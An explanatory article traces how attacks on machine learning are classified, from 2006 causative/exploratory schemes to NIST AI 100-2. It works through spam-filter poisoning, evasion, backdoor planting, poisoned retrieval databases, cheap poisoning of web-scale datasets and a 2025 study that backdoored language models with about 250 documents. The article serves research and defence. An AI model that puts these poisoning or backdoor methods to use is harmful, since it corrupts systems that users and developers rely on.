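# Classifying attacks on machine learning, from causative and exploratory attacks to NIST AI 100-2

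## Learning systems, attackers and the first attacks on spam filters

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and of defences against those attacks. A learning system, or learner, such as a spam filter or a language model, derives its decision rule from data. Anyone who can shape the data, or find inputs that the rule gets wrong, can attack the learner in ways that an ordinary program does not allow. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, defined the field more briefly as the study of effective learning techniques against an adversarial opponent.

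Researchers have classified attacks on machine learning since 2006. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, turned their categories into a common vocabulary in two reports, dated January 2024 and March 2025. Both are numbered NIST AI 100-2 and titled *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*.

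### Training, deployment and error

Most early examples of attacks on learning systems involved spam filters and network intrusion detectors. A spam filter labels each incoming email as spam or legitimate, and an intrusion detector labels each event in network traffic as normal or an intrusion. To build either one, a developer collects correctly labeled past examples, and a training algorithm searches a family of candidate rules for the one that best matches the labels. The developer then deploys that rule on new messages or traffic. This procedure makes sense only if new data resemble old data, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity and that attackers have good reason to violate.

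The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter in the early 2000s, is simple enough to write out. Training consists of counting how often each word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the score of a message with features $X_1, \dots, X_n$ (mostly words) as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

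A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts as much. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words in each class as independent of one another, which they are not. It worked despite this, and the programmer Paul Graham reported in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* that his version missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000.

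Each message can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The points whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates the messages the filter labels spam from those it labels legitimate. A false negative is a spam message that reaches the inbox, or an intrusion that passes as normal traffic. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, or normal traffic that sets off the alarm. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, so adjusting it only trades one kind of error for the other.

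In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues reserve "attack" for actions aimed at the learner and "intrusion" for those aimed at the computer system it protects. For example, sending an exploit to a web server is an intrusion, while sending a stream of odd but harmless packets so that the detector learns to treat such exploits as normal is an attack.

Mail and traffic change, so operators retrain on recent data, either at intervals or continuously (online learning). This gives outsiders a regular way to add to the training data, because anyone can send the filter mail. Barreno and colleagues point out that an online learner by definition changes its rule over time, which lets an adversary shape the change, and that a gradual attack of this sort may be hard to detect.

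A large language model goes through more stages than a spam filter. In pre-training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples and on ratings of the model's answers, so that the model follows instructions better and declines some requests. A company that builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before it receives the user's text. The company may also connect the model to documents, such as web pages or a mailbox, and to tools that search, run code or send messages. The system prompt, the user's words and the retrieved documents all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. An outsider may therefore have written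 some of the pre-training text or some of the document that the model is reading. The model outputs free text or an action, whereas a spam filter outputs one of two labels.

### Security properties and the use of a classification

Computer security has older terms for what an attacker can break. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means that nobody alters data or the working of a system without authority. Availability means that authorized users have timely and reliable access to a system. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its staff's mail. An outsider who recovers a private message from the filter's responses breaches confidentiality. A spammer who gets past the filter breaches integrity. A rival breaches availability by making so many customers' orders land in the spam folder that the company turns the filter off. Writers on machine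 learning have often used "integrity" and "availability" more narrowly, as labels for particular patterns of error.

A classification of attacks lets a defender list possible attacks before they happen. In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) used one to relate published attacks to each other, organise defences and look for kinds of attack that researchers had neglected. He found that few people had studied how an attacker might corrupt training data to block legitimate mail, so he and his collaborators built two such attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. One made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training messages.

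A classification scheme should have a place for every attack, and only one place for each. Defenders will leave an attack off their list if the scheme has no place for it. If an attack fits in two places, two analysts may file the same incident under different headings, and their counts can't be compared. The 2006 scheme had no category for leaks of training data until Huang and colleagues added privacy violations in 2011. They also noted that an attacker can tamper with both the training data and later inputs in one coordinated plan, so a single attack can span training and use.

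### Attackers and learners before 2006

Theorists had an adversary in their models two decades before anyone drew up such a scheme. In 1985 Leslie Valiant, whose mathematical model of learning from examples is a foundation of the field, allowed for malicious errors in the examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in full in 1993, asked how high a rate of such errors any learning algorithm can tolerate. In their model the algorithm draws examples one at a time. With probability $1-\beta$ it gets an honest example. With probability $\beta$ it gets anything at all, chosen by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the algorithm's internal state. As Barreno and colleagues summarise the result, a learner that must keep its error below $\varepsilon$ can in general succeed only if

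$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one kind of message makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of all mail, and the learner must work out from examples whether that kind is spam. Correctly labelled examples of it arrive at a rate of $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$. The adversary makes every corrupted example a message of the same kind with the wrong label, and these arrive at a rate of $\beta$. When $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, both labels appear equally often and the data look the same whichever is correct. No algorithm can then do better than guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

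For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1% of the examples, and for 1% it is 0.99%. Errors do far more harm when somebody chooses them than when they are random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), which still cites Kearns and Li for the limit, notes that many efficient algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy when labels are flipped at random, at any fixed rate below one half. The limit is the most that an ideal learner could tolerate, and real filters can fail far below it. SpamBayes became unusable when 1% of its training examples were malicious.

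Spammers, meanwhile, were mostly editing their messages, not deliberately tampering with anyone's training data. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, counted only two ways past a Bayesian filter, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones, and judged that spammers' current tricks were not working. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes a 2004 talk in which he tested such tricks against POPFile, a Bayesian mail filter. Padding a short spam message with random words got 0.04% of the modified messages delivered. His other attack used feedback from a web bug in each message, a remote image that signals the sender when a mail program loads it, so he knew which messages had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those messages. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had used it to find a small set of words that got spam past the first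 filter. He called the attack impractical because switching off remote images defeats it.

Graham-Cumming's article roughly classifies attacks as passive or active, depending on whether they receive feedback from the filter, and as type I or type II, depending on whether they try to get spam delivered or to cause false positives. He then described a new attack that these categories do not distinguish from the old ones. He set up a filter that retrained itself on every message using its own classification, and sent it spam messages whose body was a single invented eight-letter word. Each new word enlarged the spam side of the database, which lowered the estimated probability of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through, and the share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%.

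By his definitions this attack is passive and type I, like padding a message with friendly words. But the one-word messages change the filter and padding does not, so the remedies differ. An operator can stop the one-word attack by purging rare words or by not training on everything. People at the time called both attacks "Bayesian poisoning", but later writers use "poisoning" only for corrupting the training data or the model itself.

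*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the editing of messages as a game between a classifier's owner and an adversary. The owner incurs a cost for each feature measured and each error made. The adversary incurs a cost $W_i(x_i, x_i')$ to change feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ and gains when a malicious message passes. Let $\text{gap}(x)$ be the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that reduces the score by at least $\text{gap}(x)$, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth, so a spammer will not make edits that stop an advertisement from selling anything.

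Finding the disguise that takes the attacker the least effort is NP-hard to do exactly, because the knapsack problem is a special case of it, but rounding the scores gives a good approximation quickly. The classifier's owner can then compute which disguises are worth the attacker's effort and build a new classifier that allows for them. Dalvi and colleagues report that in spam experiments this classifier could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

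The game makes strong assumptions, though. Each side knows all the other's costs, and the adversary also knows the trained model and assumes that its owner does not suspect an attack. The adversary can alter only malicious messages, so the game does not cover an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead let the attacker learn about the filter by submitting test messages and seeing the verdicts. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a penalty for each change to a message. Without needing to reconstruct the filter, the attacker must find a message that passes with the lowest total penalty, or close to it, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For linear filters such as naive Bayes, with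 features that are either present or absent and the same penalty for every change, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can always get within twice the lowest penalty, even though deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete.

They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled by hand. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes, and 27.6% against a maximum entropy filter (also a weighted sum with a threshold, fitted in a different way), the search could not start because no swap of words in the body changed the filter's classification. In the remaining runs, the attacker's cost was within 17% of the lowest possible more than half the time and never more than 50% above it. The attack took a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list.

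In their companion study of "good words", the attacker has a more modest goal, to find a reusable list of words that would help any spam message get past the filter. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it towards a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and probably lie close to the decision boundary. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter barely blocks, and any word that gets it through is a good word. The figures below give the number of words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

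| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No testing, words chosen from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, which fits Graham-Cumming's 0.04% figure. With no attacker, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but it was much weaker than naive Bayes against an attacker who could test it, because it put heavy weight on a few words.

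Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. Under good-word attacks, the two filters blocked 63% to 99.9% less spam. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages that included the doctored spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They did not test an attacker who writes messages to spoil the retraining, the kind of adversary Kearns and Li had modelled.

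In March 2006 Barreno and colleagues put both kinds of attacker into one scheme, with axes for the attacker's influence on the learner, the security violation and the specificity of the target. These are the main documents that carried the scheme forward:

| Date | Document | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Barreno and colleagues | Sorts attacks on learners along three axes |
| May 2008 | Barreno | Places published attacks in the scheme and counts at least eight classes |
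| October 2011 | Huang and colleagues | Adds privacy as a third security violation |
| January 2024 | NIST AI 100-2, first edition | Sets a common vocabulary for predictive and generative AI |
| March 2025 | NIST AI 100-2, second edition | Revises it and names misuse enablement as an attacker's objective |

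## Influence: attacks during training and attacks on a trained model

The first axis of the 2006 scheme, influence, is whether the attacker can change what the learner learns. Barreno and colleagues defined a causative attack as one that alters training through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack does not alter training but discovers information by other means, such as probing the learner with test inputs or analysing it offline.

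A defender needs to know which kind of attack is under way because the remedies barely overlap. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed defences against each kind, all of which they called speculative. Against causative attacks they proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated rules so that a few strange examples have less influence on what the model learns. They also proposed testing the trained detector on a reserved set of known intrusions, since a detector that misses unusually many of them may have learned from tampered data. Against exploratory attacks they proposed keeping the decision boundary secret and looking for sudden clusters of inputs close to it, which could mean that somebody is probing.

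### The two games

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, restated the two kinds of attack as games between a defender and an attacker. Both games begin with the defender choosing a learning algorithm $H$, a procedure that turns a dataset into a decision rule. In the exploratory game the attacker then chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing the inputs that the finished rule will have to classify. The rest follows in order:

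1. A distribution $P_T$, which the attacker cannot touch, yields a training set $X$.
2. Training produces the rule $f = H(X)$.
3. The attacker's procedure produces a distribution of new inputs, $P_E = A_E(X, f)$, using whatever the attacker knows about $X$ and $f$.
4. A set of new inputs $E$ comes from $P_E$, and the defender pays the total cost of the rule's answers on it.

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\bigl(x, f(x), y\bigr)$$

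Here $y$ is the true label of input $x$, and $C$ is the cost of answering $f(x)$ when the true label is $y$. The causative game adds one move, in which the attacker chooses a procedure $A_T$ that determines $P_T$. In some settings the attacker fully controls a share of the training examples, and in others the attacker can only slightly bias how the data are generated.

The causative attacker also controls $A_E$, so they can do everything an exploratory attacker can. The exploratory game is therefore the special case of the causative game in which $A_T$ changes nothing. "Causative" means that the attacker has the additional power to tamper with training, and it does not specify when the harm occurs.

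One of their examples combines an attack during training with an attack on the trained model. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If a filter records only which words a message contains, the two messages have identical features, so training on the harmless one as legitimate mail makes the filter more likely to pass the advertisement. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts, and it works poorly for advertisements that rely on words strongly associated with spam.

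Newsome and colleagues' "red herring" attack of 2006 works even when the defender labels every sample correctly. It targets Polygraph, which derives signatures of malicious programs from captured samples. The attacker puts a meaningless extra feature into every sample that the defender captures for training. Training then produces a signature that requires this feature, so the attacker evades it by releasing copies without the feature.

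### Moving a sphere

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues calculated exactly how much effort one causative attack requires. The learner is an outlier detector, a common tool where examples of intrusions are scarce. It draws a sphere of fixed radius $R$ around the mean of its training points and classifies everything inside as normal. It retrains repeatedly and, as a precaution, adds a new point to the training set only if it has classified that point as normal. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point $G$, such as a packet carrying an exploit, which starts outside the sphere.

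Every accepted point pulls the mean towards itself. The accepted point that pulls hardest towards $G$ lies where the line from the centre to $G$ crosses the surface of the sphere, so in each round the attacker puts all of that round's points there, exactly one radius from the current centre. Suppose the attacker places $\alpha_i$ points in round $i$, and let $M_i$ be the number placed so far. With $u$ as the unit vector towards $G$, the new centre is

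$$\frac{M_{i-1}\bar X_{i-1} + \alpha_i\,(\bar X_{i-1} + R\,u)}{M_i} = \bar X_{i-1} + \frac{\alpha_i}{M_i}\,R\,u$$

Since $\alpha_i = M_i - M_{i-1}$, the centre moves by $1 - M_{i-1}/M_i$ radii in round $i$. In the first version of the model there are no honest points, so nothing resists the first round and the centre moves a full radius. Adding up $T$ rounds gives the total displacement in radii:

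$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

The attacker does best by placing one point per round. Then $M_i = i$, round $i$ moves the centre by $1/i$ of a radius, and the total is the harmonic number $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1M$. Eleven points move the centre 3.02 radii. The total grows very slowly because each new point is averaged with all the earlier ones, so moving the centre five radii takes 83 points and ten radii takes 12,367.

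An attacker who has only $T$ rounds needs more points. The first round uses one point, so the ratios $M_{i-1}/M_i$ multiply to $1/M$ whatever the schedule, and the sum of numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are all equal. The running total should therefore grow by the same factor in each round, which gives

$$D \le T - (T-1)\,M^{-1/(T-1)} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad M \ge \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

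These schedules all move the centre at least three radii:

| Rounds | Points placed in each round | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 6, 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 16 |
| 11 | 1 in every round | 11 |

As the number of rounds grows, the lower bound on $M$ falls towards $e^{D-1}$. When $D$ is three radii, this limit is about 7.4, which no attacker can reach exactly because the number of points must be a whole number.

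Honest data make the attack much harder. Suppose $N$ honest points already support the sphere, so the total weight rises from $N$ to $N + M$ during the attack. Each round's step, $1 - M_{i-1}/M_i$, is never more than $\ln(M_i/M_{i-1})$ when the totals include the honest points. The logarithms add up to $\ln\bigl((N+M)/N\bigr)$, so $D$ cannot exceed that, and

$$M \ge N\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

With 100 honest points and a target three radii away, the bound is $100(e^3 - 1)$, about 1,909 points. Placing points one at a time takes 1,919, so the bound is nearly tight. Doubling the honest data doubles the number of points the attacker needs, and each additional radius of distance multiplies that number by a little under three.

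The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the current centre, and that no honest points arrive during the attack. Barreno and colleagues mention steady honest traffic as an extension without working it out, but a rough calculation shows that it would matter. Suppose honest points all fall at the original centre and the attacker supplies a share $p$ of the incoming points. The attacker's outward pull balances the honest points' inward pull when the centre has moved $p/(1-p)$ radii. With less than half of the traffic, the attacker never moves the centre a full radius. With more than half, the sphere eventually leaves the honest points behind. The precaution of training only on points accepted as normal then helps the attacker, because the detector rejects the honest points as outliers and trains on the attacker's points alone.

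### Probing and slipping past

The 2006 definition of an exploratory attack mentions only discovering information, but the same paper's summary of attacks also classes finding an intrusion that the detector lets through as exploratory. An attacker can do either without the other. For example, a spammer can send thousands of test messages to map a filter without advertising anything, or replace suspicious words with synonyms without sending any tests.

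The definitions changed over the next few years. In his 2008 thesis, Barreno described exploratory attacks simply as taking place after training. By 2010 they were defined as attacks that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". Probing, in which the attacker queries the classifier and uses its answers to choose the harmful input, had by then become one of several techniques. Lowd and Meek's search for good words, for example, combines probing the filter with getting past it.

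In 2002, Tan and colleagues evaded an intrusion detector called stide by using their knowledge of how it worked. Stide compared short sequences of a program's system calls (requests to the operating system) with sequences recorded during normal use. The researchers rewrote exploits of two standard Unix programs to achieve the same results with different calls. The shortest abnormal sequence in the rewritten exploits was longer than the window stide examined, so the detector raised no alarm.

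Stopping the attack by Tan and colleagues required a detector with a longer window or better features. Limiting queries or feedback would not have worked. In 2006, Sculley and colleagues used better features against disguised spam. Their features matched character sequences inexactly, so an added, missing or substituted letter no longer hid a word. This defence works whether or not the spammer has been probing the filter.

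Later terminology separated the two activities. The 2025 NIST report lists probing as "query access", a capability that an attacker may have, and classifies using queries to reconstruct a model as model extraction, a privacy attack. Getting a harmful input past a trained model is called evasion.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually state evasion as a search for the smallest change that works. Let $x$ be an input that the model $f$ handles correctly, $t$ the output the attacker wants and $V$ the set of inputs that would still serve the attacker's purpose. The attacker solves

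$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta \in V$$

The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert$ measures the size of the change. For an image, it might be the Euclidean length of the change in pixel values or the largest change to any one pixel. The set $V$ ensures that pixel values stay within their range, that modified malware still runs and that a modified advertisement still sells something. The adversary of Dalvi and colleagues solves a similar problem but minimizes money instead of distance, seeking the cheapest disguise worth sending.

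A linear model shows why very small changes can be enough. Suppose the model flags $x$ when $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$ is positive. The shortest change that takes a flagged input to the boundary has length $s(x)/\lVert w\rVert$ and points directly against the weights $w$. If the attacker may change each number in the input by at most $\varepsilon$, he can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ by shifting every number by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the score falls by about 150. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.4.

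In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks for image classification have the same weakness, and they coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network give a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues independently published a related gradient method that year. Later methods find smaller changes. One of the best known, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step along the gradient of the model's error and then brings the total change back within the permitted size.

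Attackers outside the laboratory seem to do little of this. NIST cites a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images. The formula still describes what those attackers wanted, but they had no reason to look for the smallest change, because a page only has to look right to a hurried victim.

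### How poisoning and evasion replaced the older words

Every attack is either causative or exploratory, since it either affects training or does not, but some attacks are neither poisoning nor evasion. The 2025 NIST report defines poisoning as interference with a model during training, whether the attacker inserts malicious data (data poisoning) or modifies the training process or the model itself (model poisoning). This is wider than the 2006 definition of a causative attack, which mentions only influence over training data. For example, it includes attacks on federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server, and a malicious device can send a false update without tampering with anyone's data.

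Evasion is narrower than "exploratory", because an attacker can also query a deployed model to learn about its training data, or send it inputs that take unusually long to process, without making it give a wrong answer. NIST therefore uses "poisoning" and "evasion" for particular attacks, and "training-time" and "deployment-time" for the broader categories.

The change of vocabulary has led to at least one misclassification. NIST traces evasion back to Kearns and Li's 1988 work, but their adversary corrupts training examples, which is poisoning by NIST's definition. The 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues classifies the same work under causative attacks. NIST names a 2006 attack on worm signatures as the first known poisoning attack, which makes sense only if the history excludes theoretical attacks.

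### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built BadNets, which NIST calls the first backdoor poisoning attack. They added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. They also showed that an attacker who cannot change labels can still plant a backdoor, though this usually takes more poisoned examples.

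A backdoor attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and then on an input at deployment. In the 2006 scheme a backdoor is causative, because it alters the learner. But using a backdoor looks like evasion, since the attacker adds a patch to an image and a trained model gets it wrong. The 2010 causative game describes the attack well, because the attacker uses $A_T$ to plant the association and $A_E$ to supply the trigger. NIST classifies backdoors as poisoning and notes that they require control of both training and test data.

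The red herring attack of 2006 also has this double requirement, although NIST says that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that do. The attacker must plant a feature during training and later send inputs chosen to exploit it. The attack works like a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of a feature.

Some triggered attacks work without the attacker supplying or changing the later input. NIST describes poisoning that makes a language model give degenerate answers to queries containing a particular word or phrase. The attacker has to supply the phrase if it is a rare string, but if it is a company's name, customers will type it themselves and the attacker has nothing more to do after training. NIST calls this case targeted poisoning. The two attacks can look alike in the training data, but they differ in who supplies the trigger.

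Defenders can miss a backdoor because ordinary testing happens without the trigger. Checking a detector against known intrusions, as Barreno and colleagues proposed, would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the test inputs happened to contain the trigger.

### Learners that never stop training

In the sphere example, the detector must accept each attack point as normal before the point can do any damage. When the point is sent, it is a small exploratory attack, an input placed with knowledge of the boundary so that the detector will accept it. It becomes causative when the detector retrains on it. Graham-Cumming's one-word spam messages worked the same way, because his filter trained on every message it received. The sender does the same thing whether or not the operator retrains, so the class of the attack depends on the operator.

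A definition based on time fails for a continuous learner, which has no "post-training" period in which an exploratory attack could take place. Barreno and colleagues addressed this in 2010 with a repeated game in which training and use alternate and each side remembers earlier rounds. Inputs that the attacker produces with $A_E$ in one round can then be training data in the next.

NIST gives the example of detectors that watch for attacks on plant machinery. These often retrain on data collected during operation, because the readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while this data is being collected can teach the detector to treat them as normal, so that a later attack producing the same signals raises no alarm. Users of a chatbot could mount a similar attack if its owner fine-tunes it on logged conversations. One way to classify such cases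 is to ask whether the learner's rule would be different without the input. If so, the attack is causative, however and whenever the input arrived.

### Poisoned retrieval databases

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that it did not learn in training. The system searches a collection of documents, called a knowledge base, for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. PoisonedRAG showed that text planted in the knowledge base could make the system give the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Phantom showed that a single crafted document could serve several purposes.

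Planting a document in the collection a language model retrieves from changes none of the model's parameters. If the learner is taken to be the language model, the attack is exploratory, because training has finished and the attacker has only influenced an input. But it resembles poisoning in other ways. The attacker plants the document in advance and need not be present when it takes effect, and the document affects the answers to other people's questions until somebody removes it.

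Whether planting a document in a RAG system is a causative attack depends on what counts as the learner. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest ones. Those examples are its decision rule, so adding one is training, and corrupting one is a causative attack. A RAG system also looks up the closest stored items, but it passes them to a language model instead of counting labels. If the whole system is the learner, planting a document is causative too.

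NIST classifies "knowledge base poisoning" by the attacker's capability, listing it under indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads at run time. The report's glossary defines poisoning as an attack in the training stage, so the name doesn't match the category. An analyst who searches an incident database for "poisoning" may find attacks that don't involve training data.

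The category also affects the remedy. Deleting a planted document from a RAG system ends the attack, whereas retraining the model does not help. If the training data was poisoned, deleting it after training does not fix the model, so the developer has to retrain the model or repair its parameters.

### Getting bad data into a web-scale training set

Most early work on poisoning assumed that the attacker could modify the training data, which is easy to believe of a spam filter. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this assumption also holds for the very large datasets used to train modern models.

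Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each. The maintainer doesn't distribute the images, for reasons of size, privacy or copyright, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them. The images can change after the maintainer indexes them. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The buyer can then serve any image at the listed address, and every later download of the dataset will include it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the person training a model get different views of the same dataset.

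They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked those by images per dollar. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For 60 dollars, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists.

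In earlier experiments, poisoning 0.01% of such data was often enough to plant a backdoor or cause a chosen misclassification, but the attacker also wrote the captions. Someone who buys a domain can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, so they have to find domains whose existing captions suit their purpose. The prices show that access to the data is cheap, but not how well an attack with fixed captions would work.

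Their second attack, which they call frontrunning, applies to datasets built from periodic copies of a site that anyone can edit. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to get into a copy. But the copying process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a given page. An edit made just before then stays in the copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it on the live page moments later.

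Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either sort on a web-scale dataset when they published. They notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted their main defence against split-view poisoning, a cryptographic hash for each item that lets downloaders check that it has not changed. This check also rejects images that their owners have innocently resized or re-encoded, and it does not help against pages that were already malicious when the maintainer indexed them. They recommended defending against frontrunning by copying pages in random order, or by holding new edits back long enough for moderators to revert them.

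### A near-constant number of documents

For some time, experiments on poisoning the pre-training data of large language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker must therefore plant more. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 of the poisoned documents described below.

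In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount an earlier study of training efficiency had found best, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 72 models.

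The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable under a language model. A perplexity of 200 corresponds to an even choice among 200 tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

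With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the increase at the end of training was above 200. The poisoned text amounted to about 420,000 tokens in every run, so its share of the training data fell as the models grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
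| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A second set of experiments tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model processed and hardly at all on the rate. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this.

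They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and repeated some of the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted through fine-tuning, notes that earlier work had found that tens of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, were enough.

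These results seem to conflict with Kearns and Li, whose limit is a share of the examples, and with the sphere, where the attacker's effort grows in proportion to the honest data. A plausible reason is that honest text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Kearns and Li's adversary, however, has to match the number of correctly labelled examples of one kind, and honest points hold the sphere's centre in place. Souly and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. Some dilution does occur, since the language-switching backdoor worked less often after at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had only three cases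 to compare and declined to draw a rule from them.

The study covers a narrow set of behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250 documents trained models to produce gibberish, not to read a system's memory or send out its data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The paper concludes that poisoning the data pipeline has become more plausible, but that nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a complex data-stealing routine in a frontier model.

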